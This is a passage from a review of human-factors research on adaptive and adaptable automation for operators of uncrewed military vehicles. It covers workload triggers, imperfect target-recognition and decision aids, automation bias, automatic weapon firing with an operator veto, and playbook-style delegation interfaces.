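The ratings describe tasks, but the same task may overwhelm one operator and bore another. In 2009, Army modellers chose a separate threshold for each member of a tank crew in each segment of the mission. This allows for differences between jobs, but a tired gunner and a fresh one still get the same threshold.

Adding up ratings also assumes that a harder task takes more attention away from the others. Parasuraman and colleagues recount a 1978 flight simulation by Walden and Rouse that fits this assumption poorly. People took longer to deal with events in the aircraft's subsystems when they also had to fly, but the difficulty of the flying made no difference.

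A model can also overlook the work that automation creates. Kennedy (2005), in a thesis on automation for the Army's planned vehicles, argued that automation changed soldiers' work without relieving them of tasks. On Mitchell's revised visual scale, scanning, searching and monitoring are all rated 6.0. If software searches the video for targets but the gunner has to monitor the software continuously, the visual load therefore stays at 12.0. A modeller who rated the automated task at zero would wrongly predict a lower load.

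Parasuraman and colleagues also doubted that models would work in combat, because an enemy will try to create situations that nobody has modelled. This is less of a problem for a live workload model than for a schedule, because the live model only requires a list of the open tasks. It would still need ratings for a task that no one had anticipated.

### When to start and when to stop

Workload models agree fairly well with people's own ratings. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation Invoking and Revoking*, simulated an operator who received information from several uncrewed vehicles and had to report threats and changes. The model's predictions correlated highly with established workload questionnaires, and the model predicted workload better than many physiological measures. This makes models a serious alternative to sensors,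 but it does not by itself show that a model can identify the minute when a particular operator stops coping.

Rusnock then used the model to compare rules for starting and stopping the automation. Earlier researchers had largely neglected these rules because they mostly compared adaptive systems with manual ones. The choice of starting threshold could involve a trade-off between workload and situation awareness. For stopping, she compared a fixed duration with a rule that ended the automation when workload fell to a set level. Fixed durations were better for workload, while stopping at a set workload level was better for situation awareness.

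A likely reason is that a fixed period lets the operator clear a backlog, while a threshold returns the work sooner and so keeps the operator involved. But the workload and awareness in this comparison came from simulated operators, so the results follow from the model's assumptions, and an experiment with people could come out differently.

In the gunner's example, a stopping threshold can make the automation switch on and off repeatedly. When software takes over the video, the total drops from 40.5 to 23.6. If the automation stops whenever the total is below 40, it stops at once, the total returns to 40.5, and the automation starts again. Lowering the stopping threshold to 30 would not help, because 23.6 is below that too. Physiological triggers can get into the same loop.

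A workload model can avoid this problem because it can also calculate what the total workload would be if the gunner took back the video task. During the radio message, that total is 40.5, so the automation stays on. When the message ends, the total falls to 29.2 and the gunner can have the task back. A sensor can't provide this number because it measures only the operator's current workload.

### Learning which mode suits the operator

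In his master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Workload-based Automated Interface Mode Selection*, Compton (2012) tried to fit the automation to each operator without a fixed schedule. His software learned by trial and error when to automate tasks and how many to automate. It was designed to use the least automation that would maintain performance, so that the operator stayed aware of the situation.

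The method, Q-learning, keeps a score for every automation mode in every situation. After trying a mode, the software updates the score:

new score = old score + learning rate × (reward + expected future reward − old score)

Suppose full manual control at high workload has a score of 10. The operator then does badly, so the reward and expected future reward add up to 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new score is 10 + 0.5 × (4 − 10) = 7. If another mode has a score of 8, the software will now rank it above manual control at high workload.

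Compton tested people on a simulator with tasks modelled on a drone operator's: monitoring systems, tracking, assigning vehicles and managing resources. He found a correlation between workload and performance for each person. He then built a software stand-in for each participant and had the learning program practise on it. The program learned the stand-in's strengths and limits and increased its potential performance.

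The thesis therefore shows a gain for the stand-ins, but does not show that the people themselves would have done better. A stand-in can practise for as many missions as the program needs, and its abilities do not change while the program learns. A real operator would have to work with some bad modes while the program discovered that they were bad. People also change how they work when the automation changes. Compton planned for some of this by letting the software keep learning as the operator's skill developed.

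### Combining the operator's state with the mission's

A combined trigger can use signals from the operator to detect that help is needed, and the state of the mission to determine which help to give and for how long. If the signals indicate strain while a radar image is open and its deadline is close, the system can slow the aircraft concerned until the operator has released its weapons. If they indicate strain during a backlog of faults, the system can list the faults instead. Wilson and Russell already used the mission to time the end of help in a variant that kept the aid on until weapon release.

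Requiring two signals to agree also reduces unnecessary help. Wilson and Russell's networks detected about 80 percent of difficult periods and raised false alarms in about 10 percent of easy ones. Suppose a task backlog occurs in 90 percent of overloaded periods and 20 percent of calm ones, and the two signals err independently. A trigger that requires both would detect 72 percent of overloaded periods and raise false alarms in 2 percent of calm ones.

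Requiring both signals would cut unneeded help from 5.8 minutes an hour to about 1.2 for an operator who is overloaded 3 percent of the time, but it would miss slightly more of the overload. A trigger that needed only either signal would catch 98 percent of the overload but give about 16 minutes of unneeded help an hour. The benefit of requiring both is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a difficult image can affect the recordings and cause a backlog even when the operator is managing well. Boeing's console for DARPA required both signals.

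In *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) propose a broader combination of workload, situation awareness and trust in the automation for people who control swarms of 30 or more drones. Remedies for problems in these areas can conflict, since giving an operator more information may improve awareness but also adds work. Their system therefore addresses workload first, then awareness, then trust. It can reduce workload by grouping similar tasks, delaying less urgent ones or raising the level of automation, and it uses the more disruptive measures only as workload climbs.

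Kohn and colleagues also subtract the load caused by the system from the operator's overall load, which leaves the load from other sources, such as a conversation in the room. This could help a designer choose the remedy. Automating drone tasks relieves an operator whom the drones keep busy, but it may further reduce a distracted operator's already limited contact with the swarm. The proposal is a design framework, though, and its order of priorities is based on reasoning about how the three states affect each other.

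The US Army is working towards a combined trigger for helicopter crews in its Holistic Situational Awareness-Decision Making programme (HSA-DM). *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management* (Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues, September 2022) describes the plan. The system would adapt what pilots see, hear and feel through their controls, based on the situation, their current workload and the change in workload expected in the next phase of the mission.

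At the time, the programme was still working out how to measure workload. Five Army test pilots flew simulated medical evacuations in poor visibility, on routes that took 23 to 30 minutes. The researchers turned obstacle warnings and a more automated flight control system on or off, and added obstacles and missile warnings to the routes. They recorded brain activity, heartbeat, eye movements, control inputs and the pilots' own ratings during the flight, but did not use these measurements to trigger automation.

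Preliminary results supported the researchers' choice of events for raising workload and showed that pilots could give ratings while flying. Godfroy-Cooper and colleagues warn that an average over a whole flight mixes the effects of workload with those of changes in speed, height and heading. They therefore want to analyse the recordings around individual events, and a trigger would need the same precision.

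### The triggers compared

The table also includes the performance and physiological triggers for completeness. The delays and drawbacks are those of the systems tested, and newer equipment may do better.

| Trigger | Signal | Delay before it reacts | Cost to the operator | Typical false alarm | Use with several vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission event | A listed event, such as a missile battery coming into range | Almost none | Learning the rules beforehand | The event happens, but the operator has time to spare | Boeing's console, together with physiology |
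| Operator performance | Scores or completion times | About 2.5 minutes in the Army's 2009 experiment; three slow tasks in the Air Force's | Sometimes an extra task, such as reporting map changes | A few unlucky misses, or slowness caused by checking the automation | The Army's 2009 experiment; the Air Force's ALOA experiments |
| Physiology | Brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements | Several seconds, with a ten-second window | Wearing sensors, fitting them and calibrating the software | Effort or muscle activity in an operator who is coping | Wilson and Russell; Christensen and Estepp |
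| Workload model | The summed ratings of current or planned tasks | None, and it can start before the peak | None during the mission | A skilled operator handles a load that the model rates as too high | Rusnock, with simulated operators; the scheduled condition in the Army's 2009 experiment, which its researchers called model-based |
| Combination | The operator's state and the state of the mission | As long as the slowest signal, if all must agree | The costs of every signal it uses | A busy mission and a hard-working operator who needs no help | Boeing's console, with three participants |

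## Which tasks are handed over, and what happens when the automation is wrong

A trigger determines when automation starts, but the designer must also choose which task it takes over. That choice affects how much relief the operator gets and how much harm a machine error can do. For operators of armed uncrewed vehicles, the main candidates are target cueing, route planning, assigning tasks to vehicles, and the steps leading up to weapon release.

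### How the four tasks compare

Time is a rough guide to a task's load on the operator. In Miller's 15-minute missions on the Air Force's ALOA simulator, the 30 images took an average of 12.0 seconds each, or 40 percent of the mission in total. Five reroutings at 25.3 seconds each took 14 percent, and five allocations at 10.9 seconds each took 6 percent. Images had a similar share in the Army's 2009 scouting mission, where 20 targets with a limit of six seconds each could take 120 of the 300 seconds. These shares are upper limits, because completion times include any delay before the operator turned to the task.

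| Task | Stage it automates | Load it can remove | What the operator must still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cueing | Acquiring and analysing information | Large: up to 40% of the mission in both simulations | The image behind each cue, and the images without a cue |
| Route planning | Choosing an action | Moderate: up to 14% of Miller's missions | Whether the route crosses a threat area or arrives too late |
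| Assigning tasks to vehicles | Choosing an action | Small: up to 6% of Miller's missions, probably more with larger fleets | Whether the vehicle has the right sensor or weapon, and what else it would have done |
| Arming and release | Carrying out an action | Few commands, but tight deadlines | Whether the target is the right one and the order still stands |

Checking takes time too, because a fully automated task becomes a monitoring task, as *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) recalls. The saving is therefore

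time saved = time by hand − time to check − (error rate × time to redo the task)

Suppose an operator takes 12 seconds to process an image by hand and 8 seconds to check the software's answer, and must redo by hand the one in five that the software gets wrong. Automation then saves an average of 12 − 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 1.6 seconds per image. That helps explain why Miller's participants were no faster with high automation of the images than with low.

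Target-cueing software may mark something that isn't a target, which the operator can check by looking at the marked image. It may also miss a target, and then nothing on the screen prompts the operator to look. Suppose the software screens 1,000 images, 20 of which show a target, and flags 90 percent of the images with targets and 5 percent of the others. It flags 18 real targets and 49 false ones, so the operator has to look at 67 images to check every cue. To find the two missed targets, the operator would have to search the other 933 images, which is the work the software was meant to take over.

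Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice from automation to automation bias and missing advice to complacency (*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can mean following it even when other information contradicts it (*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

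Operators have more time to correct route errors. A route through a threat area stays visible on the map until the aircraft gets there, which may take minutes. But a planner that revises several routes at once gives the operator more to inspect. Chen, Barnes and Kenny, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, studied software called RoboLeader, which could change the plans of four ground robots as the mission developed, so each revision could leave the operator with four new plans to check.

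A poor assignment is harder to spot, because the vehicle carries it out normally and some other target is handled worse as a result. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* describes two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed missile capabilities and mission requirements in detail, with a little filtering. The other used a search algorithm to narrow the options and showed them graphically. Military users generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but felt the graphical one did not show enough for them to understand the problem. The graphical display saved work partly by leaving out information the operator needed to check the match.

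An error in weapon release is different because nobody can undo it, and the Air Force's ALOA experiments left that step to the operator.

### The rule: automate the information, limit the decisions

In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo propose that software in Army systems can take over the gathering and analysis of information to a very high degree. They would have it help with decisions only to a moderate degree, unless designers can guarantee that it is always right, which they rarely can. For decisions that involve lethality or safety, a person should take part in the process and make the final choice.

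The rule is based on the assumption that operators who receive information without a recommendation still weigh the options, and so have a chance of noticing when the machine is wrong. It is also based on the assumption that operators tend to follow recommendations without checking them, especially if the machine is usually right.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give a separate reason for keeping lethal action under human control, which is that a person is always responsible for the outcome. Someone must also be able to override a lethal system when the commander's goals change, friendly forces are at risk, or something happens that the automation can't handle. Both reasons would still apply if software became better than people at identifying targets.

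In the earlier four-stage model, from which the rule comes, reliability matters for information automation as well. Very high levels should have no significant drawbacks, particularly if the algorithms are highly reliable. A designer who remembers only "automate the early stages" could apply the rule to target recognition software that isn't highly reliable.

### When a decision aid is wrong

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested how people use imperfect aids, in an experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recount. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. The software helped in one of four ways:

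- Information only: a list of possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, but no ranking.
- Low decision automation: a ranked list of all the pairings.
- Medium decision automation: the three best pairings.
- High decision automation: the single best pairing.

The recommendations were correct either 80 or 60 percent of the time. When they were correct, people made more accurate choices with the aids, and the gain grew from the unranked list to the single recommendation. Reliable decision aids also made people significantly faster. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the unranked list.

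This supports the distinction between automating information and automating decisions, but it does not show that moderate decision automation is safe. A ranked list of every option leaves the operator plenty of room to choose, yet people still did much worse when the ranking was wrong. This evidence suggests that the problem starts when automation ranks options instead of only showing them, so offering three suggestions instead of one does not avoid it. The researchers still recommended a moderate level of decision automation because it leaves room for the operator's own input.

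Wrong advice also did more damage when it came from the 80 percent aid than from the 60 percent aid. People who rarely see an aid fail have less reason to check it. This doesn't make the better aid worse overall. The share of decisions spoiled by bad advice is

(1 − reliability) × share of wrong advice that the operator follows

Assume that people follow 90 percent of the wrong advice from the better aid, which errs 20 percent of the time, and 60 percent of the wrong advice from the other, which errs 40 percent of the time. The better aid then leads to errors in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 percent of decisions, and the other in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent. The better aid leads to more errors only if people follow its wrong advice at more than twice the rate they follow the other's.

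Even an unranked list could lead to a bad choice if its facts were wrong, for example if the software gave the wrong distance between two units and the operator had no other way to judge it.

### Is naming a target a decision?

Under the four-stage model, identifying a target is part of analysing information, so software may do nearly all of it. In an older experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) instead counted a recommendation about a target's identity as decision automation. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, participants identified and engaged aircraft in an air-defence task, using an aid that gave either such a recommendation or status information about the target. When the aid was imperfect, performance suffered more with recommendations than with status information.

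By that classification, the recognition software in the Army's 2009 experiment was a decision aid, since it identified targets for the operator. An operator shown an image with a box around a shape must still judge what the shape is, but if the software labels it "enemy tank", whoever decides on an attack relies on that label. A designer could therefore follow the Army's rule fully and still produce the kind of aid that misled people in these experiments.

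Aids that only supply information can also cause trouble. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. With a reliable aid, controllers found conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. With an imperfect one, they performed significantly worse on this primary task. There was also a marginal trend towards worse performance with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, which fits the difficulty of checking for something the software has not shown. Controllers and drone operators do different jobs, but the result weakens the claim that errors are harmless when the software only supplies information.

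### Four levels of help at MIT

The MIT experiment that supplied waiting times for the capacity estimates also tested four kinds of decision support, one of which took over weapon release. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) describes the experiment briefly, and *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it in full.

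The twelve participants, aged 20 to 42, were students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each supervised four aircraft in two 30-minute sessions, which ran about four times faster than real time. Each session had 19 targets. The original plan left 30 seconds to spare before each target, but unexpected events such as new threat areas forced the operator to replan. The quiet session had 7 of these events and the busy one had 13, which came in groups of two or three within a minute.

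Each participant used one of the four aids. The step numbers refer to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale:

- Manual (step 1): a text table of strike times, arrival times and the next action due.
- Passive (step 2): the same information as a colour-coded timeline for each aircraft.
- Active (step 4): the timeline, with busy periods highlighted and suggestions for relieving them, such as moving a strike.
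- Super-active (step 6): the timeline, plus software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it. A warning box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action.

The maximum performance score was 1,000. Operators earned points for destroying targets and assessing the damage, and lost points for striking the wrong targets, flying through threat areas and returning late.

In the quiet session, scores did not differ significantly between aids. In the busy session, the group with the active aid did worst. The super-active group did significantly better than the active group, but not significantly better than the manual or passive groups. Over both sessions, the differences between aids were marginally significant, and chance alone would produce differences that large in about one experiment in 13.

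The active aid performed badly even without giving false information. It suggested a fix for one conflict at a time, and the fix could create another conflict later. It also highlighted busy periods 10 to 15 minutes ahead as strongly as those within the next five minutes, although the distant ones were much less certain. Under pressure, operators treated all of them as equally likely. They also kept requesting strike delays at the last moment, when the chance of approval had fallen to nearly zero, although a request 15 minutes ahead would almost certainly have succeeded.

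The result conflicts with a 2002 Air Force study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, in which a medium level of automation gave the best performance and awareness. In that study the software carried out an action after the operator approved it. The MIT aid suggested schedule changes and left the operator to fire the weapons, so the two "medium" levels had little in common.

### What automatic firing did to workload and awareness

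The passive and super-active groups had the same timeline and differed only in whether the operator or the software armed and fired the weapons, so comparing them is the clearest way to judge the effect of automating that step.

Aircraft spent less total time waiting for attention in the super-active group, where firing was automatic, than in any other group, though the differences from the passive and active groups were of borderline significance. Operators' workload ratings hardly differed between aids. The super-active group took about as long as the manual group to answer questions in the chat window, and longer than the passive and active groups, which suggests that its operators had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think that operators who no longer gave the firing commands had to work harder to keep track of events. Each group had only three people, so slower typing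 could also explain the slower replies.

Cummings and Mitchell report that the super-active group understood the current situation best, and suggest that operators with fewer actions to perform had more time to watch. According to the full report, the researchers dropped the chat answers as a measure of awareness because they did not agree with the observers' ratings. The ratings of current understanding combined how often aircraft took repeated hits in threat areas without any intervention and how long they waited at targets because the operator had lost track. An aircraft is much less likely to wait at a target when software fires by itself, so part of the higher awareness score may reflect the software firing on time. The ratings of how well operators anticipated events did not differ between aids.

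Sometimes operators received a chat message, with a sound, saying that a target had been cancelled. An aircraft could fire automatically if it was at its planned target, armed and inside the time window. The automation didn't check for cancellations, so the operator had to prevent the strike. Participants struck eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busy session. Each of the twelve participants nominally had three chances to make this error in the busy session and two in the quiet one, for totals of 36 and 24. The error rates were about 19 and 4 percent, or somewhat higher, because some operators never got an aircraft to the cancelled target.

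Cummings and Mitchell see signs of automation bias because the super-active group, which had automatic firing, struck more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups. But the manual group, which had no automatic firing, also struck more than those two groups, and the differences between aids were far from statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that overloaded people overlook cancelled orders, but weak evidence that automatic firing makes this worse.

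The experiment also had no condition in which software prepared the weapon and fired only after the operator approved (step 5 on the scale), although the rule that leaves lethal action to a person favours that arrangement. It therefore can't show whether asking for consent would have prevented the wrong strikes, or whether busy operators would have approved them by habit.

### A veto measured in seconds

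Automatic firing with a veto requires someone to be watching while each warning is displayed. With 19 targets and two actions for each, an operator in the MIT simulation could face 38 warning boxes in 30 minutes, an average of one every 47 seconds. If each stayed up for the full 30 seconds and none overlapped, a veto decision would be pending for 19 of the 30 minutes. The operator would also have to check each warning against the latest orders while rerouting other aircraft.

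The Army's Patriot air-defence system allowed less time. In its automatic mode, operators had about 15 seconds to reject a launch, according to Cummings and colleagues, who consider that too short to rule out false radar tracks or friendly aircraft. Crews typically left the system in this mode. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery's radar after receiving a warning that it was targeting him.

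The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, so the text may have changed.

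US targeting doctrine is also moving from approval towards supervision. The April 2026 revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as a person initiating actions. If monitoring comes to mean a veto within a time limit, operators would be in a similar position to the super-active group at MIT. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

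### Imperfect target recognition under load

De Visser and Parasuraman (2011), in *Adaptive Aiding of Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the case closest to this one: an operator of several air and ground vehicles using a target recognition system that makes mistakes. In their first experiment, the system had low, medium or high reliability. Overall, the operator and system together did better than either alone.

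One would expect this if the software and the operator tend to miss different targets. Suppose the software finds 70 percent of targets and the operator, searching independently, finds 60 percent. Together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88 percent. If overload cuts the operator's rate to 20 percent, together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 76 percent. The operator then adds only 6 percentage points to what the software finds alone, down from 18. False alarms would add up in the same way unless the operator had time to reject them.

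De Visser and Parasuraman's second experiment compared no recognition system, static automation and adaptive automation that followed the task load. Participants reported higher trust, higher self-confidence and lower workload with adaptive automation than in the other two conditions. De Visser and Parasuraman do not claim an additional performance benefit from adaptive automation. They conclude that operators can benefit from imperfect static automation even under high load.

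Trust is a benefit only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. An operator who trusts an imperfect recognition system more may also check its cues less, as people seem to have done with the more reliable aid in the experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman. Lower workload is good for the operator either way, but it could come from the system taking over some of the work or from the operator no longer checking its cues.

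In a later experiment, McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014, *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*) had two-person teams run a simulated air defence at two levels of load, with an aid at three levels of reliability. Performance declined as load rose, but a reliable aid limited the decline, and the interaction between load and automation was significant on every performance measure. The aid's reliability therefore matters more under high load, which is when adaptive automation would switch the aid on.

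### Help comes when the operator is least able to check it

The central objection to adaptive automation is that it hands over a task because the operator is overloaded, which is when the operator has the least attention for noticing a wrong cue. The busy MIT sessions had seven wrong strikes and the quiet sessions had one, which suggests that checking suffers quickly as workload rises. The handover can add to the problem, since *What to Automate* (2013) warns that changing the level of automation may temporarily reduce the operator's performance.

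Adaptive automation doesn't produce more unnoticed errors than automation that is always on. Suppose software cues one target a minute, a tenth of its cues are wrong, and the operator is overloaded for 15 minutes of an hour. Suppose also that the operator catches 80 percent of wrong cues when calm and 20 percent when overloaded.

| | Wrong cues per hour | Unnoticed while calm | Unnoticed while overloaded |
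|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 6.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| On only during overload | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

In calm periods, adaptive automation has the operator do the task by hand, which avoids unnoticed automation errors, though the operator makes a few errors of their own. In busy periods, which matter most, it protects against a wrong cue no better than static automation does. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that adaptive automation cures complacency.

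Comparing automation with no automation is harder because the errors are of different kinds. Suppose 100 possible targets appear while the operator is overloaded. Working by hand, the operator identifies 70 correctly and misses the other 30 for lack of time. Software that is right 90 percent of the time, with nobody checking it, identifies 90 correctly and 10 wrongly. The software is better only if a wrong identification is less than three times as bad as a missed one.

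In a scouting mission, a wrong identification may well be less serious than three missed targets, because another sensor or patrol can correct a false report. In a strike, it can kill friendly soldiers or civilians, and few commanders would consider that less serious than three missed targets. Handing target recognition to the same software could therefore be sensible on one mission and dangerous on the next, and the software's accuracy figure would not show the difference.

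Defenders of adaptive automation can reply that it frees attention for checking the software's output. De Visser and Parasuraman's first experiment gives this some support, because operators and software together did better than the software alone, so the operators must have contributed something. But operators may spend the freed attention elsewhere. In the Army's 2009 experiment they spent it on the map and the radio, and the researchers reported nothing about how people checked the recognition software. Checking also has to be much quicker than doing the task by hand. A cue that shows the image and the features behind the identification would help. Army researchers recently studied this kind of design question in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a report on how transparency and handoffs affect workload, awareness and trust.

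Another response is to let software cue the operator but never decide. The experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman supports this, provided that the cue doesn't rank or name what it shows. This reduces workload less, since the operator still has to judge each image. An operator who had no time to identify 20 targets in five minutes may not have time to confirm 20 boxes either.

A designer can also automate tasks other than target cueing, such as routing or radio messages. The operator still inspects the targets directly, and a machine error does less harm. But routing and allocation together took up at most a fifth of the time in Miller's missions, so automating them frees less time than cueing would. Slowing the aircraft, as Wilson and Russell did, gives the operator more time without adding a cue to check.

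In the busy MIT sessions, one operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to look after all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and routed an aircraft through a threat area. Overloaded operators may neglect some of their vehicles whatever the designer intends, so software could take over the neglected ones and hold them at a safe distance. The software would not need to identify any targets, but an aircraft that is holding can still miss its strike window.

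## Letting the operator call for the automation

Designers can also use adaptable automation, which lets the operator decide which task to hand over and when, so software doesn't have to detect an overload. This makes the system more predictable, which answers much of Billings and Woods's objection, but making these decisions adds a task when the operator is busiest. In the RoboFlag experiments of 2005, operators benefited from flexible control over four robots, but not over eight.

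### Calling a play

Setting a separate level of automation for every task would take a lot of attention, so researchers borrowed the idea of a sports team's playbook to make delegation quicker. A coach calls a play by name, and each player knows what to do. *Designing Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007) proposes the same arrangement for operators and software, with a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft. The software can act on the name of a play because it and the operator share a model of the work that breaks each task into smaller ones.

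An operator who calls "search this valley" can let the software choose the aircraft, plan their routes and point their cameras, or can insist on two particular aircraft and leave the rest to the software. Naming only the task takes seconds, and each extra instruction takes longer but leaves the software fewer decisions to get wrong. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argue that delegation should aim for all the flexibility that a human supervisor has.

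A play like this also automates allocation and routing together, so it should avoid the mixed automation levels that slowed operators in the Air Force's fixed-level experiments, at least until the operator takes back one of the tasks.

Ruff and Calhoun describe FLEX-IT, a prototype built by the Air Force Research Laboratory. The operator could fly an aircraft with stick and throttle, call a play aloud, or use a method in between. One such method was the "noodle", a bendable line extending from the aircraft's symbol on the map. The operator shaped the line with the stick and throttle, and the aircraft followed it. Nineteen operators of uncrewed aircraft found the concept promising. Pilots and gamers who later tried a version for several aircraft in 90-minute sessions also found it promising, but they wanted it to be more flexible and easier to use. According to *Supervising and Controlling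 Unmanned Systems*, people who tried an interface by Calhoun and colleagues with four such control modes wanted to combine several of them in a single task.

Drawing a path with the noodle typically took less than a minute, and Ruff and Calhoun estimate that it saves 90 percent of the operator's attention. If drawing takes one minute, that implies a path that takes about ten minutes to fly, leaving nine for other vehicles. But the estimate compares drawing the path with flying it by hand, which someone supervising several aircraft would rarely do. Drawing would save less attention when compared with setting a few waypoints, the points on a map that a vehicle travels between.

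### Capture the flag with four robots and with eight

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested delegation in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opposing robots. They directed their robots with waypoints, automated plays or both.

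In the first of three experiments, where the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive, the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened mission time. In another experiment, participants performed best when they could use both plays and waypoints, although they rated their workload slightly higher. Having both probably helped because operators could use waypoints to correct a play that didn't suit the situation.

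The last experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005) describes in detail. They differed in how many robots one command could cover and in what the operator could order. A play was a behaviour such as patrolling a border, and a "superplay" combined several plays into a tactic for a group of robots, such as offence or defence.

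| Type of interface | Robots per command | Available commands |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | One | Waypoints |
| Restricted | One | Plays |
| Restricted | All | Waypoints |
| Restricted | All | Superplays |
| Flexible | Any group | Waypoints |
| Flexible | Any group | Plays |
| Flexible | Any group | Superplays |
| Flexible | Any group | Waypoints, plays and superplays |

Participants did better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but Parasuraman and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared with eight. Furukawa, who took part in the research, says in one passage that the advantage was "somewhat reduced" and in another that it was eliminated.

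He attributes this to the extra work of choosing among so many options. An operator who can command any group of robots has 15 groups to choose from with four robots and 255 with eight. Operators don't consider every group, but picking a suitable one takes longer with eight robots. Participants did rate their workload higher with eight.

Furukawa tested the idea with a simulated operator, running 1,000 one-minute trials for each interface and number of robots. He assumed the operator takes longer to decide when there are more options and intervenes more often with eight robots than with four. For plays given to any group, for example, he raised the probability of an intervention from 0.1 to 0.2. The simulated workload mostly followed the participants' ratings, but it was too low for the two interfaces that commanded all robots at once. Raising the intervention probabilities for those two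 improved the match.

Furukawa concludes that the simulation may support his explanation. But he had built it into the model as an assumption, so the simulation shows only that the explanation is possible. It also estimated workload, not how often the operator would have won. In the larger games, the opponent also had eight robots, so participants may have been too busy reacting to use their extra options, however hard it was to choose among them.

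Participants rated their workload lower when they could call plays than when they had only waypoints. An overloaded operator may therefore benefit from plays without benefiting from many ways to give them. A designer who expects overload could offer a few ready-made plays and keep the finer controls for quieter periods.

RoboFlag compared flexible with restricted interfaces, but software did not change the level of automation by itself in either. The comparison therefore can't show whether the operator or an automatic trigger should decide when to change it.

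### Choosing the level in the Air Force simulator

Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman made that comparison in 2012 using the laboratory's ALOA simulator. In some missions, the trigger based on task times set the automation level for image analysis. In others, the same participants set the level themselves and could change it at any time by making a selection in a window.

Ruff and Calhoun report that participants did slightly better on a change detection task when they controlled the level of automation, but took slightly longer to analyse an image. They give neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so this is weak evidence for or against operator control. Kidwell and colleagues reported that adaptable control raised workload.

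They suggest that delegating keeps operators involved and alert to unexpected events. The slower image analysis fits their view that managing the automation level adds work. But participants may have chosen more automation than the trigger would have given them. The attention this freed could explain the better change detection, and choosing itself might have contributed nothing. A yoked comparison could separate these explanations.

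Participants differed in how much automation they chose. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the highest level, where they had to respond only to veto the software's answer. Less extraverted people tended to choose the medium level, where the software needed their consent. Ruff and Calhoun call this correlation very strong. The trigger would have treated two people with the same task times alike, whatever their personalities.

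### What the case for adaptable automation requires

Calhoun argued for adaptable automation in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (*Human Factors*, 2022). She had worked on performance triggers for a decade and had published another study of one with colleagues the year before. A designer who prefers adaptable automation relies on several claims about operators, and the evidence for them is uneven.

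One argument for letting operators call for the automation is that they know better than software when they need help. The triggers in the earlier experiments had obvious faults, such as a threshold that almost everyone failed. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* argues more generally that even a credible measurement does not necessarily identify a person's mental state, predict harm or justify stepping in. Operators also know things that sensors can't pick up, such as that a quiet period is about to end. Miller's participants, for example, wanted help before a batch of images arrived.

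But operators who know that work is coming don't always act on it in time. The MIT operators requested strike delays too late, and many of Miller's participants put off the images in favour of easier tasks. People who do this might also call for automation too late or for the wrong task.

Another claim is that operators stay more aware of the situation if they control the automation. The 2012 change detection result supports this, with the reservations above. In *Teaming With Technology*, a review of 35 studies, Johnson (2025) reports that operators who could choose lower levels of automation for practice had better situation awareness and felt more competent. However, operators who choose to practise may already be more attentive.

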